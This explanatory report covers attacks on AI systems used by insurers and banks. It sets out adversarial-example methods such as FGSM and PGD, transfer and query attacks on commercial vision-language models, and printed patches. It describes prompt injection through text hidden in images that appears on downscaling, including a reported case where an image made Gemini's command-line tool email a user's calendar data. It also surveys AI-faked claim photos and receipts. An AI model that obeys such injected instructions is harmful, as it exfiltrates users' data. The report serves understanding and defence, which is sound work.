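# Manipulated images, false news and hacked machines as threats to the AI that businesses rely on

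## Which parts of a company's AI can an outsider manipulate?

Banks, insurers, traders and other firms use artificial intelligence to interpret data from outside the firm and act on it. An insurer's model estimates the damage to a car from a customer's photograph. A trading program reads the news and places an order. A delivery robot works out its position from satellite signals and camera images. An outsider can influence the outcome in each case by changing the system's inputs or by breaking into the system. Computer scientists call the study of deliberately misleading such models adversarial machine learning. For businesses, it overlaps with the much older problems of fraud, market manipulation and hacking.

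### Use in finance

Financial firms have adopted AI widely but give it little freedom to act alone. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority used AI. The detailed questions went to a smaller group of 105. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of that group had deployed AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal), but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. The 46% whose agents can carry out actions within predefined rules are of more interest to an attacker. Under a rule such as "pay any claim under a set amount", a model's mistake can lead directly to a payment.

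The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of financial firms surveyed worldwide were adopting AI at some level. In risk and compliance, the most common uses were fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%). The report's highlights give no separate figures for identity checks or insurance claims made with photographs, but according to Tech Monitor, 95% of insurers in the UK regulators' 2024 survey used AI.

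Large institutions, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Private investors have more freedom. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, note that the broker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

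### One claim, from photograph to payment

In this invented example, an insurer pays small car claims from photographs, though real systems differ in detail. A driver dents a door, opens the insurer's app and takes a picture, which is the source. The app sends the picture with the time, the place and a short description. The insurer's servers shrink the file and attach other data, perhaps a price list for repairs and the weather that day. All this makes up the data feed. A model then estimates the damage and its cost. It may be a plain image classifier or a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Ordinary software makes the decision by comparing the estimate with a limit, say £1,000, and a fraud score with another limit. If both are below their limits, the payment system sends the money. Otherwise the claim goes to a human adjuster.

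The input is the easiest part for an outsider to reach. Any policyholder can send an insurer a photograph, for example, so an attacker needs only a policy and a phone.

The data behind the model takes more effort. The insurer trained its model on something, most likely old claims and perhaps public pictures, and will train it again on newer claims. The model may also look up prices or policy documents while it works. Whoever can write into those collections can shift later decisions, including decisions on claims that the attacker has nothing to do with. The damage is also hard to undo. As FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024) points out, a firm cannot take single items back out of a trained model; to be sure of removing them it has to retrain the whole thing. (FS-ISAC is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which financial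 firms exchange intelligence on cyber threats.)

An outsider can also attack the machines and software behind the AI, including the phone, the servers, the model file, the settings and the passwords. Someone who breaks into these can raise the £1,000 limit or replace an account number without deceiving the model. Much of this software comes from outside suppliers. Third-party products made up 53% of the AI systems that UK firms classed as highly material, DIGIT reported, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. One break-in at a supplier could therefore reach many insurers at once. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own security assurances, according to 凤凰网.

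An outsider who has not broken in cannot change the decision rule itself, but can learn it by trial and error. A fraudster who notices that claims for £900 go through in minutes, while claims for £1,100 take a week, will know to keep false claims to about £900.

### Five attacks and the access they need

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often in a way people do not notice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed in specific ways. A person still recognises the sign, but the model in a self-driving car might classify it as something else.

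In information injection, an attacker supplies false content that the system treats as evidence. The attack doesn't change how the model reads its input, and the system errs while following its own rules. Wang and Saxena describe the idea for trading agents, which are programs built on a language model that read market data and news and issue buy, sell or hold orders. Their attacker can only post text on a public channel such as X or Reddit, and cannot see the agent's prompt or model or access its code or a broker account. The agent is instructed to act on news, and an invented report takes the form those instructions call for.

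A faked photograph can do the same to an insurer. Suppose a generator produces a convincing picture of a crushed bumper and the insurer's model returns "crushed bumper, £800". The model has described the picture correctly, but the bumper doesn't exist. Better image recognition alone cannot solve the problem of fake claims, because the insurer would still pay this one even if its model resisted every manipulation of pixels.

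Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data that a model trains on or retrieves from. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) adopts a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model until it is useless, and targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a small number of chosen inputs. Because the model otherwise works as intended, routine accuracy tests can easily miss targeted poisoning. Poisoning a document store overlaps with information injection. Wang and Saxena distinguish the two by the access the attacker needs. A poisoner has to write into a curated collection, whereas the attacker they study uses a feed open to everybody.

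Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker can type it into the prompt (direct injection) or leave it in a web page or file that the model later reads (indirect injection). FS-ISAC warns that the text can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it. A classifier that only grades damage in pictures has no instructions to override, but an insurer that replaces it with a vision-language model takes on this risk.

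Intrusion is unauthorised entry into a machine, an account or the software around the model. Vehicles, drones and robots also face sensor spoofing, in which an attacker sends a machine's sensor a false signal, such as a false satellite-navigation position, without entering its computers.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The ability to submit an input; knowledge of the model helps | Small changes to the pixels make a scratch score as a crushed door |
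| Information injection | A public post or an ordinary customer account | A generated picture shows damage that never happened |
| Data poisoning | A way to write into the training data or the document store | A run of false claims enters the next training set |
| Prompt injection | The prompt itself, or any text or image the model will read | Writing inside the photograph tells the model to approve the claim |
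| Intrusion | Entry to a machine, an account or a supplier | The payment goes to a different bank account |

### How the grouping changed

Brundage and colleagues, whose work began with a workshop in 2017, sorted threats by whether they endanger digital, physical or political security. They counted adversarial examples and data poisoning as digital threats, crashing autonomous vehicles as physical, and manipulated video as political. They called poisoning and adversarial examples "novel unresolved vulnerabilities", distinct from ordinary software flaws. Most of their report, however, dealt with attackers who use AI, and business writers did not always separate this from attacks on AI. TechTarget's *Threats of AI include malicious use against enterprises* grouped bots, fake video and tampering with training data together. Dixon's World Economic Forum article, *What is adversarial artificial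 intelligence and why does it matter?*, defined "adversarial AI" as the malicious use of AI, which excludes attacks on AI. By February 2024 FS-ISAC had adopted a classification built around the AI system itself. It covers prompt injection, poisoning, excessive permissions, compromised suppliers and "multi-modal threats", meaning injected prompts against models that take images or sound as well as text. A diagram places these threats beside the application, its document store, the hosted model and the training process. The framework also covers hallucination, bias and ethics, which need no attacker. In a judgement now almost three years old, its companion paper said that criminals' working use of AI was still limited and mostly a matter of social engineering, or tricking people.

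### White-box and black-box attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, especially its parameters, and can calculate the gradient, which is how much each small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The insurer keeps its model on its own servers, so a dishonest claimant starts with a black box. But if the insurer built on a model that anyone can download, the claimant can practise on the public version first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a transfer attack, meaning one that is built on one system and used on another.

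Much of the research assumes a white box, where the attacker can see the model's inner workings, but there is little sign that criminals work that way. The best-documented case is network intrusion detection, in which a model flags hostile traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes an earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It argues that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients and that operators do not design these detectors for outsiders to query. The most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

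The argument about queries does not apply well to insurance, because a claims app is meant to answer anyone who files a claim, and the sender learns something about the model from each answer.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack changes the system's output, under the definition the study uses. The last clause does a lot of work. Wang and Saxena first run their trading agent on clean data to get a baseline decision, then add one piece of false content and run it $R = 10$ times. If $d_r$ is the decision in run $r$ and $d_0$ the baseline, then

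$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}[d_r \neq d_0],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. A switch from hold to sell is a success, but so is a change in the number of shares. Another team could reasonably demand a particular trade, and would get a lower number from the same runs.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much such choices can change a result, with an example from jailbreaking, the use of prompts or settings to get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an established rival on the same model. But the new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is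 $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment and counted single responses, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the measured success rate. In another example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system.

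A firm may need to know both how often an attack succeeds on a single try and how often at least one of many tries succeeds. The first rate applies to a forged claim sent once, while the second applies when an insurer's app lets a customer retake the photograph until they get the estimate they want. The insurer can change which rate applies by limiting retries.

Even an accurately measured attack success rate doesn't show how often a company will lose money. The altered picture has to survive the app's compression, the estimate has to fall under the limit, the fraud checks have to miss it, and the company has to pay before anyone reviews the claim. To use invented numbers, if an attack fools the model 90% of the time, half the altered pictures survive compression and a fifth of those pass the other checks, then 9% of attempts ($0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2$) end in a payment. Someone also has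 to want to try the attack, and photographing an old dent may be easier.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applied this kind of test to supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some attacks would not have served any likely goal of a real attacker. Ordinary security measures, outside machine learning, could largely have prevented others. Academics had attacked some production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Such demonstrations prove that a working product has a weakness, which a laboratory test cannot do, but they involved no actual theft.

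The review predates the spread of AI agents, and firms that lose money this way may not notice or may not say so. In the 2026 UK survey of financial firms, DIGIT reported, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. The survey figures reflect expectations and do not include a count of losses.

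## How does a small change to an image mislead a model?

An image model receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Many models work on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. Changing every value by 2/255 is therefore the same as raising or lowering each stored number by 2, which people will rarely notice. This can still change the model's answer completely if the attacker correctly chooses which values to raise and which to lower.

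### The gradient attack

Attackers find those directions with the same mathematics that developers use to train models. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. For a picture of a dented door, the loss is small when the model gives "dented door" a high probability and large when it doesn't. During training, software calculates how a slight change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

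An attacker with white-box access keeps the model's parameters fixed and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The gradient has 150,528 entries, each giving the effect on the loss of slightly raising one pixel value. The attacker raises the values with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones. These changes all increase the loss, so the correct answer becomes less likely.

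With no limit on the changes, the attacker could simply paint a different picture. Researchers therefore cap the change to each value at some small number $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using up the whole allowance in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

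Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, because every pixel value may move by the full $\epsilon$, however small its effect on the loss. This is called the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "undamaged door", calculates the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

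With a generous limit of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of altered handwritten digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their best-known example, a limit of 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for limits from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Raising the limit made little difference, probably because the gradient is accurate only close to the original image and becomes unreliable further away.

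The remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterated form, called projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $L$ is again the loss. After each step, $\Pi$ brings any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit.

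Such a search could easily get stuck at a poor result. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs produced different altered images with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used the method in adversarial training, a defence that makes networks harder to mislead.

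### A worked example

A hypothetical screening model multiplies each of its 150,528 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts an image if the total score is above zero. Some weights are positive and others are negative, and their mean absolute value is 0.001. One photograph scores 1.0, and an attacker wants the model to reject it.

In a model this simple, the gradient of the score is just the list of weights. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change pushes the score down a tiny bit, and together they shift it by

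$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 1.18.$$

The score falls from 1.0 to about −0.18, and the model rejects the picture. A fraudster would more likely want the reverse, and the same sum lifts a rejected picture from −1.0 to 0.18. (The calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and can't move any further.)

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights have the same size and each input is equally likely to go up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.003. This is why a model can cope with a grainy photograph but fail on a manipulated one that looks clean.

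Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the total shift as $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. As images get larger, $\epsilon$ stays the same but the total shift grows with $n$. Real networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train.

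### Why an attack on one model works on another

A claimant who can't see inside the insurer's model can still try a transfer attack, with a downloadable model as the stand-in, or surrogate.

Goodfellow and colleagues already knew that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Classifiers learn any pattern that helps them predict the label, including faint ones that people can't see and that a small change can reverse. Two models trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them misleads both. Vision-language models may share even more of these patterns, because many of them use a ready-made image encoder such as CLIP to turn pictures into numbers for the language model.

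Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures altered using open models also mislead commercial ones in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. Over 300 steps, they adjusted each source picture so that five open models would encode it much as they encoded its target, both as a whole and region by region. They could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, eight times the change in the worked example. Each commercial model then described both the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

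In August 2026 the team ran the test on five recent models. The table compares the new attack with the better of two strong earlier ones.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These are high rates for an attacker who never saw inside the models and never queried them while building the pictures. The task was also demanding, because the model had to describe the subject of a different photograph. The test did not address whether the method could make a model report a scratch as a crushed door, as a false claim would require.

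Some models resist these attacks much better than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on one small open model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, when the limit was loose, but only about 2% of the time on another, Phi-3.5-Vision. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models withstood transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective against commercial models, because they differ more from the open models that attackers practise on.

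### What an attacker learns from queries

An attacker who can't see a model's gradient can use the model's answers as a partial substitute. Suppose a claims app returns a repair estimate in pounds. The attacker can alter part of the picture, submit it again and see whether the estimate rises. Enough of these comparisons give a rough gradient. Testing one input at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single step, so in practice attackers change many inputs at once, or build the attack mainly on surrogates and use queries only to guide it.

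Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, took the latter approach. They covered up parts of a picture, asked a model about what remained, and noted which parts changed its answers most. They then concentrated the attack's pixel changes on those parts. In one version, they queried the commercial target 121 times per picture. In the other, they queried only an open model, Qwen3-VL, and did not contact the target until the final test. On 100 picture pairs, querying the target raised the success rate from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

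A gain of four to six percentage points is small for 121 queries, and a firm that watches its traffic might well notice that many. Working out where to concentrate the changes mattered much more on the hardest target, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without that step, the success rate of the version that queries its target fell from 70% to 19%.

The success rates in the two studies aren't comparable, even though both used the same limit on pixel changes. Both teams tried an older method called M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 42.5% of the time for Jia and colleagues but 9% of the time for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, even though their test was easier for an attack to pass (they counted a similarity of 0.3 as a success). The teams used different surrogates and different samples of pictures, and either difference might explain the gap. A single published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often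 an attack would succeed against a firm's own model.

### Printed patches

All the attacks described so far require control of the image file. If the insurer's app accepts only pictures taken live with its own camera, the claimant has to change the scene instead. One way to do this is with an adversarial patch, a pattern that the attacker prints and sticks on or near an object. Its pixels can be any colour, because the limit is on the patch's area rather than on how much each pixel can change. People can see the patch, but they may mistake it for a sticker or decoration.

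A pattern that works in one photograph can easily fail in the next. The printer shifts the colours, the light changes, and the camera may be closer or at a different angle. The attacker prepares for this by optimising over many simulated viewing conditions at once:

$$\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(A(p, x_i, t_i),\, y_{\text{target}}\right)$$

In this formula $p$ is the patch, and $A$ places it in scene $x_i$ under viewing condition $t_i$, such as a 30-degree turn in dim light. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. At each step the software calculates a gradient for every simulated view and averages the gradients. Details that help in only one view tend to cancel out, and the remaining pattern works reasonably well in most views. The same method applies to road signs and objects in front of a robot's camera.

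Jia and colleagues used a digital version of this idea. At every step they made five copies of the picture, with brightness ranging from a quarter to four times the original, gave each a random colour balance and averaged the gradients. In a test on 100 picture pairs and six commercial models, the average success rate was 85.5% with this step and 67.5% without it. The result shows that averaging over conditions helps an attack work on unfamiliar models. They did not print any pictures, so the test does not show how well the attack would work in front of a camera.

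### Words inside the picture

Vision-language models give attackers an easier method because they can read text in images. An attacker can add words to the picture without computing a gradient. The words can serve as false evidence (information injection), such as a garage's label on a scratched bumper stating a high repair price, or as an instruction (prompt injection), such as an order to approve the insurance claim.

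False text placed in a scene can mislead models because they give written words too much weight. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which such text influenced models more than what the picture showed. One earlier system, SceneTAP, matched the font, style and position of its text to the surroundings, and the text still misled models after it was printed and photographed.

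An instruction written on an image works only if the model can follow it as well as read it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models on a photograph of a tiger with an added instruction not to describe the image. Every model could read the words when asked about them, but only the larger ones, including Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed them. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that a weak model can be safe from this attack merely because it is bad at following instructions.

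### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

A claims handler who opens the file can read any visible writing in it, but an attacker can use resizing to hide the text. Many systems shrink large pictures before the model receives them, and software calculates each pixel of the small picture from several pixels of the large one. One common method, bicubic interpolation, uses a block of 16 pixels and gives some of them far more weight than others. If an attacker changes mainly the pixels with high weight, the large picture looks almost normal while the small one contains readable text.

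In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on working products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. In the most serious case, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to the command-line tool, and text hidden in the picture made the tool email the user's calendar data to an outside address. The theft also depended on a setting that approved the tool's actions without asking the user. Trail of Bits published no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work.

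The program in *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) repeatedly adjusted a picture in response to the target model's answers. It succeeded in 84.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures.

A more recent test measured whether models read hidden text, not whether they obeyed it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as leaves and woven cloth, with text worked into the pattern. They asked four commercial models to describe each picture and report any words, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once at 64 by 64. An attack counted as a success only if the model missed the text in the large version and reported it in the small one. The attack succeeded in 54.3% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 57.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60.3% for GPT-4o and 62.7%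 for Qwen3.5-Plus, an average of 58.75%.

The effect depended heavily on how far the picture shrank. The average fell to 17.7% at 128 by 128 pixels and to 6.9% at 224 by 224. When Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages used by AI agents, the hidden text changed the agents' actions in only about 4% of cases.

For a firm, the 4% is the more relevant number, because hidden text does no harm until a system acts on it. Even 4% could matter to an insurer that pays thousands of claims automatically. The figure may also understate the risk from large files. Every picture in the test started at 512 pixels, but a phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide. Shrinking it to 500 pixels is the same eightfold reduction as in the most successful condition, and it leaves the model a much sharper picture in which to read the text.

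### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers have known how to make adversarial examples for more than a decade but still disagree about the cause, as Gorton and Lewis note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up, as in the worked example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this account's assumption that a network behaves linearly all the way from an image to its altered version, and found that it does not. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The one-step method works, so the linear argument must be partly right, but it can't be the full explanation for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of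 Adversarial Examples* (2016) focused on the boundary between classes. A boundary can separate all the training images correctly and still run at a slant so close to them that a small change moves an image across it.

Ilyas and colleagues attributed this weakness to the data. They called a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$ (coded as +1 or −1), meaning that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over images $x$ is positive. The feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. Non-robust features are useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can remove or reverse their correlation with the label.

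To show that such features carry real information, the team slightly altered ordinary pictures until a standard model assigned each one to a different class. For example, the model might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat. The team then labelled each picture with its new class and trained a new model on these pictures. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures, so it must have learned something true about cats from changes that people can't see.

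The experiment is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that models use them. It doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built some that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

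Gorton and Lewis point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Ordinary images contain few features at a time, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that the effects add up on a single target. In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues with the explanation that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features,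 leaving fewer features to store and therefore less overlap.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation based on the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For a standard classifier with 150,528 inputs, this set extended in more than 130,000 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class varied in only about 20. Most images in the set look like noise to a person. Because the set fills so much of the space of possible images, almost any picture lies close to it, and a small change can move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better, as the theory predicts, although this is only a correlation. Even the most resistant networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images.

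Several of these explanations can be true at once, and which ones apply affects how well a second supplier's model can check the first one's answer, a common precaution. If an altered picture exploits a weakness specific to one model's weights, the second model will probably classify it correctly. If it exploits features that most models learn from similar photographs, both are likely to make the same mistake. Jia and colleagues searched for changes that worked on several surrogates, and succeeded more than half the time on each of five models from three companies, so a second model may not catch an attack prepared this way.

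## How are faked and altered images used against banks and insurers?

An adversarial example makes a model misread a picture, while a faked picture shows something untrue that the model reads correctly. Fraudsters can profit from either because many firms now accept a picture in place of the thing itself. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Debevoise, gives several examples. Customers prove who they are with a photo of a passport, banks accept images of cheques, employers repay expenses after seeing a photo of a receipt, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in pictures. Image generators such as Google's Gemini 3 can now fake all of these images.

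### Damage photographs

Fraudulent claimants rarely need to invent a whole crash, because they can alter photos of real cars. The British insurer Admiral has received photos of the same damaged car with a different number plate, submitted to claim twice, and photos with rear damage added in Photoshop, according to Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. *The new face of insurance fraud*, from SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, describes "hybrid" images, in which someone photographs a real scratch and uses an AI tool to make it look worse. Because the car, street and number plate are genuine, a claims handler who checks them finds nothing wrong. Verisk, which sells claims tools to insurers, worries in *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* that many consumers don't see small edits as wrong.

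British insurers report detecting large amounts of fraud. The figures below for Aviva come from Life Insurance International, those for Admiral from Autotrade.ie, those for Allianz from *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026), and those for the industry's trade body from Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*.

| Who counted | Year | Value | Cases |
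|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva | 2025 | £233 million | more than 18,000 suspect claims |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | almost £174 million | more than 34,200 suspected cases |
| Admiral | 2025 | £86.8 million | – |
| Association of British Insurers | 2024 | more than £1.16 billion | 98,400 |

These totals cover every kind of detected fraud, including staged crashes and exaggerated injuries that need no altered picture. Aviva's average suspect claim was worth about £13,000, far more than repairing a dented door would cost, so injuries, hire cars and other expensive items probably account for much of the money. Aviva also reported more claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, where the value of detected fraud rose 39%, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims*. Admiral's total rose 71% in a year, which the insurer linked to people exaggerating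 their claims. Either increase could partly reflect better detection. Insurers also have an interest in publicising such totals, which may deter fraudsters and help justify premiums.

The figures are easy to misread. Aviva detected suspect claims worth £233 million, and faked images were only one part of that total. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, wrongly attributes the whole amount to scenes and documents faked with AI, and wrongly describes it as a financial loss. Insurance News BD's *Deepfakes Drive New Wave of Insurance Fraud* repeats another popular figure, a 300% rise in manipulated images, videos and documents at Allianz. That rise took place between 2021–22 and 2022–23, so today's image generators can't have caused it.

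Figures from software vendors need at least as much care. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* found that 99% of insurers surveyed had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation, but that includes any insurer that had seen just one such document. VentaVid, another vendor, looked for the source of the common statistic that 20–30% of insurance claims contain AI-altered media, and found no dataset or method behind it. The strongest observed figure it found was that 0.26% of 768,000 claim images in 2023, or about 2,000, were duplicates. That figure counts only reused photographs.

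### Receipts and invoices

AppZen's software checks expense claims for employers. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that none of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 were AI-generated receipts, but 70.8% were by mid-May 2026. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, puts the share at about 14% in September 2025.

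These figures are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, and employees used templates to fake receipts before they had image generators, so the rise may reflect a change of tool more than a growth in fraud. AppZen's co-founder says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

The sums are small too. In those 14 months AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, according to TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts*. The receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. The co-founder believes that employees deliberately choose amounts below the limit for automatic approval.

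A survey by Emburse, which also sells expense software, suggests that the practice is much more common. TechFinitive reports that 34% of the 2,000 professionals surveyed in the United States and Britain admitted using AI to make a fake receipt, though some had only recreated one they had lost.

All these receipts are plain fakes. An adversarial invoice would look unchanged to the accounts clerk but cause the software that reads it to give a false answer. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, built such documents for two open models, Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions about a document directly from its image. They took 1,000 invoices with five questions each and used projected gradient descent to make the model return a phrase of their choice. Only an exact match counted as a success.

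When the team could change the whole page, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. On Donut it succeeded just under 80% of the time, with a looser limit of 32/255. Answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly stayed the same, so a fraudster could change the answer for one field without affecting most of the others. The team also tried confining larger changes to a small square in the bottom-right corner, which would cover less than 2% of an A4 page and could pass for a stamp or a logo. This still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

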